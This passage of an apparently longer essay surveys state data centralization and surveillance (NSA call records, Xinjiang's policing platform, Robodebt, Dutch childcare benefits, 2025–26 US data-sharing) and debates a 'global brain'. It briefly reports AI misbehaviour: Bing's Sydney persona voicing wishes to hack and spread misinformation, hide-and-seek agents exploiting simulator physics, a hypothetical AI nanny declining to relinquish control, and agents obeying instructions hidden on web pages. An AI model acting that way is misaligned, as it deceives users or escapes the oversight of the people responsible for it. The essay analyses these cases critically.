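When a government searches for something rare, even an accurate test can flag more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose 10,000 of 10 million people are cheating, and a test is right 99 percent of the time for both cheats and honest people. It flags 9,900 of the cheats. It also flags 1 percent of the 9,990,000 honest people, which is 99,900. Only about 9 percent of the 109,800 flagged people are cheats. An official who hears that the test is 99 percent accurate may wrongly assume that a flagged person is almost certainly guilty.

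A test that is right 99.9 percent of the time would raise the share of true cases among the people flagged to half. Testing the flagged people again works better. If the second test is also 99 percent accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first's, 10,800 people remain flagged, of whom 91 percent are true cases. But a caseworker who reads the same wrong record as the program is not an independent test. Asking the flagged person for evidence is closer to one, if that person still has the evidence and knows what the accusation is.

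### American telephone records

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret court order that required the phone company Verizon to give the US National Security Agency (NSA) records of its customers' calls every day. Edward Snowden, a contractor at the agency, had leaked it along with many other documents. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The agency kept them in a central database, where its analysts started from a suspicious number and could follow its contacts for up to three steps. If everyone has 100 contacts and none overlap, the first step reaches 100 people, the second 10,000 and the third a million.

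The law was the opaque part of the programme, because the court that approved it met in secret, heard only the government's side and kept its reading of the statute secret. A citizen who looked up the statute could not have known that it covered her phone.

In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in May 2015 that the statute had never authorized the programme, and the next month Congress passed a law to end the bulk collection. Under the new law, the phone companies kept the records, and the agency had to request those connected with a particular target. These requests still brought in 534 million call records from 40 targets in 2017, according to the intelligence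 agencies' transparency report.

Judges and congressional committees had overseen the programme for years without stopping it. The leak changed that, because outsiders could then argue about the programme in open court.

### The policing platform in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, a region of western China home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim peoples, use a system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch described it in 2018 and published an analysis of its phone app in 2019. The platform combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and visits to people's homes. The app prompted officers to enter details such as a person's blood type and car colour. It also sent them to investigate people who used an unusual amount of electricity, had little to do with their neighbours or often avoided the front door. Officers reported their findings through the app.

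In November 2019 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked police documents. According to one of them, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in a single week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64 percent, to "education and training", which meant internment camps, and put another 706 in criminal detention.

The false-alarm arithmetic hardly applies here, because it requires a fact against which a flag can be checked, such as whether a person flagged for fraud took the money. If an "untrustworthy" person is simply whoever the platform and the police treat as one, no flag can be false.

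The platform centralized the information and the choice of whom to investigate, and the people it flagged often could not find out why. Within this one region, it comes close to matching all four claims of the central-system scenario. No independent body with power over the police has corrected it. The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, and China rejected the finding.

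### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits

Australia's Robodebt scheme harmed many people using simple arithmetic. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The scheme divided a person's annual income, taken from tax office records, by the 26 fortnights in a year and compared the result with the income they had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight.

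Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her average over the year is A$500 a fortnight, so the program counts A$500 of undeclared income in every fortnight of her claim. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, she appears to owe A$200 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,600. She reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but to prove it she has to find payslips that may be several years old.

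The scheme centralized the records of two agencies and the power to raise a debt. Anyone could have checked the arithmetic, but the government's legal advice was harder to see. Its lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would be unlawful unless the legislation changed. Some tribunal members later rejected averaged debts, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions, so each decision helped only one person. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing important decisions of this kind. It also wanted officials to record their reasons when they leave legal advice in draft.

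The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, says the government settled a class action in 2020 and reduced all debts based on averaging to zero, and that Prime Minister Scott Morrison apologised that June. *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the Prime Minister of Australia, whose party had defeated Morrison's, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000 and says ministers dismissed or ignored warnings from victims, public servants and legal experts for almost five years. That party had an interest in blaming its predecessors, but several of the commission's recommendations concern listening to frontline staff, which suggests a similar failure. A clerk who talks to claimants every day has local knowledge that the program lacked, such as that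 students often work for only part of the year.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International found in 2021 that having a foreign nationality could raise the score. An official reviewed the high-scoring applications but received no explanation of the scores. The authority also read the law as all or nothing, so a parent who could not show that she had paid €200 of her share of the costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit of €10,000.

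An early official estimate put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000. Many appealed, but the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. Lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing the case. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Without the model, some parents would have avoided investigation, but those investigated for other reasons would still have faced the same ruinous rule.

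### Rule by algorithm and black boxes

The Irish philosopher John Danaher made a general objection to such systems in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He took the term algocracy, meaning rule by algorithm, from the sociologist A. Aneesh. Public decisions bind people who disagree with them, and Danaher argues that these people have good reason to accept a decision only if they can take part in the procedure and understand it. A program might reach better results than any official without allowing them to do either, and overruling it becomes harder to justify as its performance improves.

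Danaher modeled this argument on a debate about rule by experts. If only good results mattered, the people who know best should govern, yet most of us would object even to wise experts who answered to no one. He argued that a law could forbid the hidden collection of data but could not simplify reasoning too complicated for people to follow. He considered resisting such systems and adapting to them, for example by requiring human review, and was not very hopeful about either.

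Frank Pasquale, an American law professor, put more of the blame on deliberate secrecy. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), he describes finance, search and credit-rating companies that watch people as if through a one-way mirror. These companies hide their methods behind trade-secret law and sometimes make them more complicated than necessary. Pasquale argues that the law can remove this secrecy because people create it. He wants qualified reviewers to have the right to inspect the companies' formulas, but he doesn't want every formula published, because that would help people cheat.

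Robodebt fits Pasquale's account better than Danaher's. A model that weighs thousands of inputs would be closer to Danaher's problem, because even an inspector with full access might be unable to tell a parent why she got her score.

One reply to both writers is that human decisions are opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics demand more of programs than of people, whose stated reasons may be stories they tell themselves afterwards. An auditor can run a program on 10,000 invented applicants who differ only in nationality, which nobody can do with a caseworker. This is a good answer to the claim that programs are always harder to check, though it assumes that the auditor has access to the program. It also leaves out scale, because a single program makes the same mistake about everyone in the same position, while four hundred caseworkers will make different mistakes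 and an applicant who is unlucky with one may do better with the next.

Another reply is that governments can build in a right of appeal. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that people have a clear path to review and an explanation in plain language, that independent experts have access to the algorithms, and that a body audit automated decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, already provides part of this. It gives people a right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorizes. Where the exception is a contract or consent, people can demand human intervention and contest the result.

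An agency could try to avoid this rule by having an official glance at each file. The ruling in OQ's case makes that harder, because a score can itself be a decision if it plays a determining role in the outcome. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice added that a person can demand an understandable explanation of how a program used her data. A company that claims a trade secret has to show the protected information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she may see. This is close to what Pasquale recommended. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government records to look for welfare fraud, because the state would not disclose enough about its risk model for anyone to check it.

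Appeals are a slow way to correct mass errors, though. If one in ten of the 99,900 honest people in the earlier example appeals, and every appeal succeeds, 89,910 wrong decisions remain. If all of them appeal and each case takes two hours, the agency needs more than a hundred full-time officers for a year. It is usually better to check first, as a 1988 US law generally requires when federal agencies match computer records to find people who should not receive a benefit. Before cutting a payment, the agency must verify the match independently and give the person notice and a chance to contest it.

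### The American order against information silos

The White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025), issued by President Donald Trump on 20 March, requires US agencies to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records so they can look for waste, fraud and abuse. Agencies had thirty days to rescind or change guidance that hindered data sharing. The order also seeks "unfettered access" to data from every state programme that receives federal money, even where a third party holds the data.

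Separate records waste money. An agency may keep paying a dead person's pension because another office holds the death certificate. But the order covers much more than death certificates, and *Pitfalls of Trump's Info Silo Executive Order Compromise Privacy*, from the watchdog group POGO, argues that it goes against good data security and helps with deportations at the expense of privacy. Most of the order's instructions apply only as far as the law allows, and the courts have had to decide what the law allows.

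The best-documented link is SAVE, an immigration database that began in 1986. For almost forty years, an agency could use it to look up one immigrant at a time. In 2025, after a second order from Trump, the Department of Homeland Security connected it to Social Security records and opened it to bulk searches, so that states could check whether their voters were citizens. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit described how these searches work in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). A state uploads names, dates of birth and full or partial Social Security numbers. Homeland Security passes them to the Social Security Administration, which compares them with its files and returns indicators of citizenship, death and foreign birth. If the state supplied only part of a number and there is a match, Homeland Security receives the full number for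 its own records, so a state's search can add to the data the department holds.

In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the enlarged system. She called it "haphazard" and wrote that the government had "knowingly trampled on the privacy rights of American citizens", as ABC News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's 'haphazard' voter-screening database* (2026) reported. On 4 September the appeals court refused to revive the system, partly because the government had raised its main arguments too late. Three weeks later, and less than six weeks before the congressional elections, the U.S. Supreme Court let it run during the appeal in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The majority thought that a 1996 immigration law probably overrides the confidentiality rules, while three justices dissented.

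One of the plaintiffs' members is a naturalized citizen in Louisiana whose Social Security file does not show that she became a citizen. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that she would probably have had to supply extra proof of citizenship, and that this gave the plaintiffs a right to sue. When the system cannot confirm that someone is a citizen, the state has to contact that person for proof. The state makes the final decision, but a voter who misses the letter could still lose her registration because of an old federal record.

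The Justice Department also tried to collect the states' voter rolls itself, and sued every state that refused. Judge Sooknanan struck down that policy on 9 October 2026, and on 2 November the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to suspend her ruling during the appeal (*Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice*, 2026). The department had argued that its letters merely asked states to "please" provide information. The judge replied that it could not say so "with a straight face", since the Attorney General was "demanding" the lists in those letters.

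Congress gave tax records stronger protection after the Watergate scandal of the 1970s. In July 2025 the tax agency, the IRS, began processing requests from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the addresses of up to 1.28 million people. The law required ICE to supply an address for each taxpayer, but the IRS program accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field, even if it was not a real postcode. The IRS handed over 47,289 records before a judge stopped it, according to a Reuters report by Raymond (2026), *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. An appeals court upheld the block on 8 September 2026. Judge Cornelia Pillard objected that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review".

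ICE's use of data from Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, shows how all four steps fit together. ICE uses a tool called ELITE, made by the data company Palantir. *Palantir/ICE connections draw fire as questions raised about tool tracking Medicaid data* (Bove, 2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reports that ELITE combines Medicaid data with other government records, marks possible targets on a map and gives a "confidence score" for each person's address. Officers can then go to the address.

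In December 2025, Vince Chhabria, a federal judge in California, ruled that ICE could receive only certain details about immigrants without legal status from the states that had sued. The next month, health officials sent ICE a file of Medicaid data on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally. NPR's Joffe-Block (2026) reported in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* that ICE passed the file to Palantir. Chhabria suspended the sharing in late May, but health officials then sent ICE the same file again by mistake. ICE deleted it, but found a day later that half a dozen users still had the January copy. An ICE official told the court that it was hard to be sure nobody had another version. Palantir told NPR that its copy was gone.

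A judge can fairly easily stop a data transfer before it happens, but once officials have copied a file, the court largely has to take their word that they have deleted it. Judges therefore have a reason to decide early, though they often will not. In a separate case, a New York judge refused to block the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) from sharing aid recipients' data because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

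### One database for AI, and a supplier's refusal

In February 2025, Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the database company Oracle, told a summit in Dubai that governments should put their data on health, agriculture, infrastructure, procurement and borders into a single secure database for AI models to use. He called this the "missing link", according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle's Ellison Calls for Governments to Unify Data to Feed AI* (2025). His reason, according to the World Governments Summit's *Oracle CTO* (2025), is that national data is often too fragmented for current models to process accurately.

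Oracle would profit from the change, but separate records are a real problem, because a model cannot compare hospital admissions with water quality if it has data on only one of them. *Artificial Intelligence as Monism* makes a similar case about companies. It proposes dissolving their departments rather than connecting them, though it acknowledges that this could destroy institutional memory and create new bottlenecks. For many purposes, connecting databases is enough. SAVE can check a voter without first moving every Social Security file into an immigration database. A government could give a health model access to monthly totals from the water agency and nothing else. A single store is more convenient, but one theft or policy change affects everything in it.

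Suppliers can also limit what a state does with its data. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or military decisions made without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and the dispute went to court. An opinion piece in Common Dreams recounts these events and accuses OpenAI of offering to do what Anthropic would not, although OpenAI said its own agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance.

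The phrase "any lawful purpose" is broad. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that US agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. The Pentagon could reply that Anthropic, unlike the government, is unelected. In any case, a company's refusal protects people only until another supplier accepts the job, whereas a law against the practice would bind every supplier and the Pentagon.

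### The case for watching everyone

Some philosophers have argued that much more surveillance may one day be necessary. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody has drawn one yet. If anyone could build a nuclear bomb out of household materials, and one person in a million wanted to use one, there would be 8,000 would-be bombers in the world. Punishing them afterwards would not save the cities they had destroyed.

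Bostrom's most extreme remedy is a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would screen the recordings, and human officers would look into anything suspicious. He estimated it might cost less than 1 percent of world output. He did not recommend building it now, and he warned that such a system could support a tyranny. He claimed only that if black balls exist and people keep inventing, a civilization without very effective preventive policing and global cooperation will probably be destroyed.

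Suppose the screening is right 99.9 percent of the time. Among 8 billion people, it flags 7,992 of the 8,000 bombers and about 8 million other people, so fewer than one in a thousand of those flagged is a bomber. Humanity might accept polite visits to 8 million innocent people to save its cities, but probably not their arrest. The system also misses eight bombers, any of whom could destroy a city. It would greatly reduce the danger but not remove it, and the world would have to live with the panopticon.

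In a 2012 article, Ben Goertzel, who helped found the Global Brain Group, described an "AI nanny" somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to surveillance systems and robots around the world. It would stop anyone from building dangerous technology, including a more powerful AI, until people understood the risks better. Its developers would design it to avoid changing its own goals and to give up control after a fixed period, such as 200 years. Goertzel thought the idea deserved study but did not claim it was the best choice.

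The time limit is a sensible precaution against permanent rule, but it would exist only in the machine's program. If the nanny decided in its last year that people were not ready, they would lack the force to remove it. In Kun's terms, they could demand an explanation but not impose a sanction.

### What autocrats cannot see

Bostrom's panopticon and Goertzel's nanny both depend on a watcher who interprets people correctly. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace doubt that an autocrat can manage this. Their essay *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) disputes the view, popularized by Harari, that AI gives dictatorships an advantage over democracies. An autocrat already has trouble learning the truth, because officials and citizens who fear him tell him what he wants to hear. A program trained on what they say and do relies on the same distorted evidence, so its apparently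 neutral findings repeat his own assumptions. He then acts on those findings, and people adapt their behaviour again.

For example, a government might use complaints to predict which districts are short of food. If the police in one district arrest people who complain, the program receives no complaints from there and rates the district as well supplied, so the government sends the grain elsewhere. Adding more data of the same kind increases the program's statistical confidence without correcting the error. Satellite pictures of the fields might help, since the arrests don't affect them, but they can't show whether people think the local governor is stealing.

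The argument is weaker if the ruler mainly wants obedience. Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023) compared unrest across China with local governments' purchases of facial-recognition AI. Unrest led to more purchases, and places that had bought more saw less unrest afterwards. The police can evidently prevent protests without understanding why people are angry. But governments also learn from protests, and one that prevents them may hear about a famine or a corrupt governor much later.

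Farrell, Newman and Wallace think democracies can make such errors too, but they expect elections and open criticism to correct more of them. Australia's ministers heard from claimants, legal experts and their own staff that the debts raised under Robodebt were wrong, but they kept sending the letters until the case reached the Federal Court.

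## 2022 to 2026: chatbots and the argument that a global brain is forming

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two and a half years later, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the whole AI industry was "building a brain for the world". The singularity of the title is the moment when AI starts to transform everything at great speed. Altman expects a gradual version, in which people get used to each improvement (Fortune, 2026).

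Altman described the brain as extremely personalized and easy for everyone to use, and he expected people with good ideas but no technical skills to benefit from it. He also expected the price of using it to fall eventually to little more than the price of the electricity. This version of the global brain is therefore closer to a public utility than to Heylighen's network, in which the users are part of the brain and do much of the thinking.

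Altman did not argue for the central-system scenario either. He suggested that the industry first solve the alignment problem, by guaranteeing that AI systems work towards what people collectively want in the long run. It should then offer superintelligence to everyone at a low price and keep it "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Society would set broad limits, and users would have a lot of freedom within them.

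Cheap access to AI doesn't spread control of it, though. A billion people can each have a personal assistant while one company trains the model behind them all, stores the conversations and decides what the assistants will refuse to do. Altman also doesn't explain who would decide that alignment is solved, and until someone does, the companies would keep the most powerful systems. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Altman is trying to convince people that everything will be fine, when by default it won't be.

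Altman does acknowledge that a small misalignment can do a great deal of harm when hundreds of millions of people rely on the same system. Suppose 10 million people a week ask a chatbot whether their chest pain needs a doctor, and an update makes it wrongly reassure one more person in every thousand, or 10,000 more people a week. A single doctor who became a little too relaxed about chest pain might mislead a few patients a year, and a colleague could disagree.

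### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

Schneider thinks people are becoming parts of a larger system, whatever the companies intend. Her Global Brain Argument has four premises:

1. AI keeps getting smarter until there is at least one hyperintelligent AI.
2. At least one hyperintelligent AI is a global brain system. It has an extensive and integrated presence on the internet, includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines, and is a complex adaptive system.
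3. People become two-way nodes in that system.
4. If all this happens, these people are part of a global brain.

The conclusion is that people who connect to the system become part of a global brain. It follows from the premises, so anyone who objects has to dispute the premises or the meaning of the words in them.

"Hyperintelligent" covers two kinds of AI. A superintelligent AI, which is still hypothetical, would outsmart people in every way. A savant system has some extreme abilities along with serious defects. Schneider counts chatbots as savants because they can write a ten-page paper in seconds but also make up facts, agree too readily with their users, repeat biases from their training data and sometimes behave erratically. She sees no reason to wait for an AI that matches a normal person, since a chatbot would have to get worse at some things to match one. She therefore considers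 the premise about hyperintelligence already true, and later progress has only strengthened the case for it.

A node is anything that supplies sensory information to the system or computes something for it. A humidity sensor or a camera filming a beach only sends information. A two-way node, which Schneider calls a d-node, also receives information and changes in response. Brain implants could turn people into d-nodes, but Schneider thinks phones are enough. A video app records which clips keep a viewer watching and uses this to choose the next ones, which affect what the viewer believes and watches tomorrow. Schneider considers this premise true as well.

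A complex adaptive system, such as an economy, consists of connected parts that learn from experience and adapt to one another. The whole organizes itself and responds to its surroundings, and its behaviour can surprise even someone who knows the rules the parts follow. Control is at least partly spread out, though the system may have large hubs. Schneider adds that such a system can become more efficient by reducing the freedom of its parts, as cells lose some freedom when they form a body. Heylighen's critics feared that a global brain would do this to people. Heylighen denied that it would, but Schneider takes the possibility seriously.

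Schneider's main example is an "Alphabet Global Brain", which could grow out of the services of Google's parent company. Search, mail, maps and documents already share data and AI models, and the company sets common goals for them. She puts Google's share of search activity at about 92 percent. Someone whose office edits everything in Google Docs can't really opt out and still do their job. Companies can make money by connecting more of their services, and governments have similar reasons to connect their sensors.

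Such a system could be under human control or autonomous, or some parts could be controlled and others autonomous. It could set its own goals without consciousness or desires. Schneider writes that an authoritarian government would want tight control over the system, but that it might become autonomous over time.

Schneider finds it hard to verify whether a global brain system exists yet. A system can have capacities that outsiders don't know about, and governments may secretly combine data from public services with their own sensors in what she calls "shadow megasystems". If no global brain exists now, she expects one within five to ten years. She finished the text in January 2025, so that means between 2030 and 2035. But secrecy may make its existence just as hard to verify then. To make the forecast testable, she would need to name some public sign of a global brain, such as services from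 several companies pursuing a goal that none of the companies set.

### Rival services and unclear borders

Heylighen was glad that nobody would control his network, but Schneider sees a danger in this, which she and her colleague Kyle Kilian call the megasystem control problem. A megasystem is a set of connected AI services, which may belong to competing companies. Each company can test and correct its own products, but no company or government has the authority to correct what the products do to one another. Schneider compares the usual safety work to studying a single bird to explain how a flock moves. She told the writer Eric Markowitz that losing control of a megasystem was far more plausible than a single AI going rogue, and harder to monitor because "you can't point to one culprit".

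This kind of trouble can arise even with very simple programs. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, presumably to be slightly cheaper, while the other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each time both programs ran, the prices rose about 27 percent. At that rate, a $100 book would pass $23 million after 52 rounds. The actual price reached $23.7 million before one of the sellers stepped in.

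Neither seller had chosen that price, and neither program had malfunctioned. With only two sellers, it was easy to see what had gone wrong, and either seller could end it alone. If a thousand companies' purchasing and pricing agents were reacting to one another, an investigator might find that every agent had followed reasonable instructions. So Schneider's problem is real, and it doesn't depend on superintelligence or anything that deserves to be called a brain.

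Schneider's megasystem problem is also at odds with the central-system scenario, because it arises when many owners run services that affect one another. If a single company bought all its rivals, it could test the services together and switch off any that caused trouble, but it would then have far too much power over everyone else. A policy that keeps companies separate would reduce the danger of central control but leave the megasystem problem unsolved.

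Users can't tell where the network they are part of begins and ends, and often the experts can't either. Schneider calls this the network identification problem. Several AI networks may use the same app for different purposes, so the app belongs to all of them. A man who asks an assistant to plan a holiday may get hotel advice based on reviews that another company's model wrote, a price from an airline's program and a map from a third company. If the advice is bad, he doesn't know whom to ask. Schneider concludes that a user like him is in a poor position to judge whether his beliefs are justified, because he can't assess the system that produced them.

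Diners similarly don't know every farm behind a sandwich. EU food law requires each business to record whom it bought from and which businesses it sold to, so inspectors can trace a bad ingredient one step at a time even though no single business has the complete list. Lawmakers could require AI services to keep the same kind of record of which other services they called on. These records would help the man with the bad hotel. They would help less with problems like the textbook's price, where each step looks normal, and would not reach a shadow megasystem at all.

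### Whether a feedback loop makes someone part of a brain

Under Schneider's last premise, people who exchange signals with a system become parts of it. Philosophers have debated a similar idea in reverse since 1998, when Andy Clark and David Chalmers claimed that an object can be part of a person's mind. Their example was Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up addresses in a notebook much as other people remember them. *In Defense of Extended Functionalism* (Wheeler, 2010) defends the view that thinking can be spread over brain, body and world, and that the outside parts count as fully cognitive. Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that a notebook only sends information to the brain through the eyes, which is very different from how parts of a brain work together.

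Schneider feels that using a laptop does not extend a person's mind. But if the connection between a person and a laptop is too weak to make the laptop part of the person's mind, it is unclear why it would be strong enough to make the person part of a brain that includes the laptop. Someone typing 40 words a minute enters three or four characters a second, while about 200 million nerve fibres connect the two halves of a human brain.

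Schneider answers that someone can be a two-way node without any extension of the mind. This is consistent but makes the conclusion much less striking, because "part of a global brain" then means little more than "in a feedback loop with a very large AI system". A person who turns up the thermostat when cold is part of the heating system in much the same sense.

A brain works without any one neuron, so people could be like neurons even if the system would work just as well without any one of them. A better test is whether a person's signals affect what other people receive. In Bollen and Heylighen's word network, each volunteer's choice changed the links that the next volunteer saw. Social media feeds work similarly, because a video that many people watch to the end soon appears on strangers' phones. A conversation with a chatbot mostly affects later conversations with the same user. It reaches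 others only if the company trains a new model on it or the user does something with the answer. Chatbot users are all connected to one hub but hardly to one another, so Schneider's argument is stronger for social media than for chatbots.

Implants might change this. In an example of Clark's, brain damage leaves a woman named Diva unable to do division until doctors restore the ability with a silicon chip. Schneider accepts that the chip would be part of Diva's cognitive system. Clark and Chalmers don't think consciousness can extend beyond the body, because it needs too much speed and bandwidth, but Vold, in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness*, argues that foreseeable technology could remove this obstacle. A network of people with such implants might deserve to be called a brain. For now, almost everyone who uses AI does so through a screen or a microphone.

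### How much the definition rules out

Schneider's full definition requires a hyperintelligent system that is complex and adaptive and draws on a large amount of internet content. The system must have many of the abilities of a human brain, such as memory, prediction and face recognition, and include nodes such as data centres, sensors and users. It must also be either leashed or autonomous.

Google's services in 2026 seem to meet the conditions. They draw on the web, recognize faces in photographs and answer questions with a general-purpose AI model. Website owners rewrite their pages to rise in the search results, Google changes its ranking, and the owners rewrite them again. This is a fair example of parts adapting to one another without anyone planning the outcome. A company controls the services, so they meet the leashed condition too. All of this except the general-purpose AI was already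 true in 2010.

If that is enough, a global brain has existed since companies put chatbots into their search engines in 2023, and the scenario is no longer a forecast. Schneider hesitates to say so, presumably because she has a higher degree of integration in mind, but she gives no threshold. She mentions that researchers could use existing measures of complexity, but doesn't elaborate for lack of space.

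A bigger problem is that the definition covers both leashed and autonomous global brains. A leashed one could be just a large company with good AI and many customers, while an autonomous one would have goals that its owners had not chosen and perhaps could not change. Google's share of the search market is evidence that a leashed global brain is forming, but it is irrelevant to whether an autonomous one is. Similarly, a reader can agree that using Gmail makes her part of a global brain without accepting that Google could lose control of that brain.

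### Evidence from a game and from Sydney

Schneider's evidence for unplanned behaviour includes a 2019 experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek in a small world of walls, boxes and ramps. Scoring depended on whether the seekers could see the hiders. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in over a ramp, so the hiders started locking up the ramps before the search began. Later the seekers found a flaw in the simulated physics that let them ride across the room on top of a box. Schneider cites the stockpiling of objects as a sign that AI systems can quickly start to seek power.

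The experiment is good evidence that competing programs find tactics nobody taught them. But the players needed hundreds of millions of games, and each team had a shared score, with training strengthening whatever raised it. When rival companies' chatbots meet on the web, they have no shared score, and the meeting does not normally change either model's parameters.

AI agents can still influence each other. An agent may keep notes, read text written by another company's model, or follow instructions hidden on a web page. Companies may later train new models on this text. Some programs resemble the players in the hide-and-seek game because they compete repeatedly and learn from the results. What happened in the game is most likely to carry over to programs that set prices, bid in advertising auctions or trade shares, and much less likely to carry over to an assistant that drafts a letter of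 complaint.

Schneider's other well-known case is Sydney, a second personality that the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, took on in February 2023. It wrote that it wanted to spread misinformation and hack into computers, and it tried to break up a reporter's marriage. Within days, Microsoft limited the length of conversations. The case shows that a model can surprise its owner and that the owner can respond, and Schneider grants that a cautious release helps with a single system. But she needs evidence about systems with different owners, which this case doesn't provide because it involved only one system.

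Experiments with many agents are a better source of evidence. *LLM-Assisted Iterative Evolution with Swarm Intelligence Toward SuperBrain* reported in September 2025 that such research involved only a few dozen agents, compared with the 200,000 in the fictional forecast *AI 2027*. Experiments have grown since then. They are also easier to interpret than events on the open internet, because researchers can first run each agent alone and then see what changes when it runs with others.

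### What an assistant can see in late 2026

In the central-system scenario, one system takes in most of the world's information as it arises. But the assistants of late 2026 mostly look things up when somebody asks, such as when a woman with asthma wants to know whether the pharmacy near her office has her inhaler.

A model's training is of little use for current information, because developers train it on data that ends on a certain date and its parameters then stay fixed until they train it again. The data may include a great deal about inhalers but nothing about whether a pharmacy has them in stock this evening. More frequent releases shorten the delay but don't remove it.

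Live search helps more. The assistant queries a search engine, reads some of the results and bases its answer on them. OpenAI reported in 2026 that search use in ChatGPT had nearly tripled in a year. AI Mode, which Google has added to its search engine, had passed 1 billion monthly users by July, according to Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call*. A search will probably find the pharmacy's opening hours, but they will be wrong if the pharmacist decided an hour ago to close early. The search won't find what's in stock if the pharmacy doesn't publish it.

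The assistant may also have stored memories of earlier conversations, including the name of the inhaler. If the woman's doctor changed her prescription last week and she hasn't mentioned it, the assistant will look for the wrong inhaler.

A connected email account could correct this, because the clinic may have emailed her the new prescription. In January 2026, Alphabet launched Personal Intelligence, which lets AI Mode and its Gemini assistant use information from a person's Google accounts if she agrees (Alphabet, *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*). She could also show the assistant her inhaler. People share their camera or screen in one in five conversations in Gemini Live, the spoken version of Gemini (Google, *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*, 2026).

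An agent can then act on the answer. Google's Chrome Auto Browse, also from January 2026, carries out tasks in a web browser and is designed to ask before it buys anything. An agent like this could fill in the pharmacy's order form. Acting also gives the agent new information. If the order is rejected, for example, it learns that the inhaler is out of stock.

Suppose a woman who is short of breath asks an AI assistant to find her an inhaler. A pharmacy's last one may be set aside for another customer, who the pharmacist knows never collects his medicine before Friday. She would hand it over if she heard that the woman was short of breath. No database contains any of this. An assistant that can telephone might learn it by asking, but only if the pharmacist has time to answer and thinks of the other customer. The local knowledge Hayek described in 1945 has become easier to reach, but the assistant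 still depends on the person who has it.

The assistant also works for one person at a time. It can read the woman's email but not her neighbour's, even if the same company stores both. The company holds far more information than any one assistant uses. If it let a model read every inbox, the model might detect from thousands of complaints that inhalers were running out across the city before any health official noticed. Privacy law, contracts and the fear of losing customers are bigger obstacles to this than technology, and a company can change its own product rules. It would still lack the records of hospitals, banks, governments and rivals that had not given it access.

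### How many people ask, and about what

ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026, roughly one person in seven worldwide, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Companies count their users in different ways, so the article also gives estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower, which uses the same method for every app.

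| Assistant | Company's latest figure | Sensor Tower's estimate, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion a week (September 2026) | 1.1 billion a month |
| Gemini | more than 1 billion a month (August 2026) | 662 million a month |
| Meta AI | 1 billion a month (May 2025) | not given |
| Grok | 117 million a month (March 2026) | not given |
| Claude | none published | 245 million a month |

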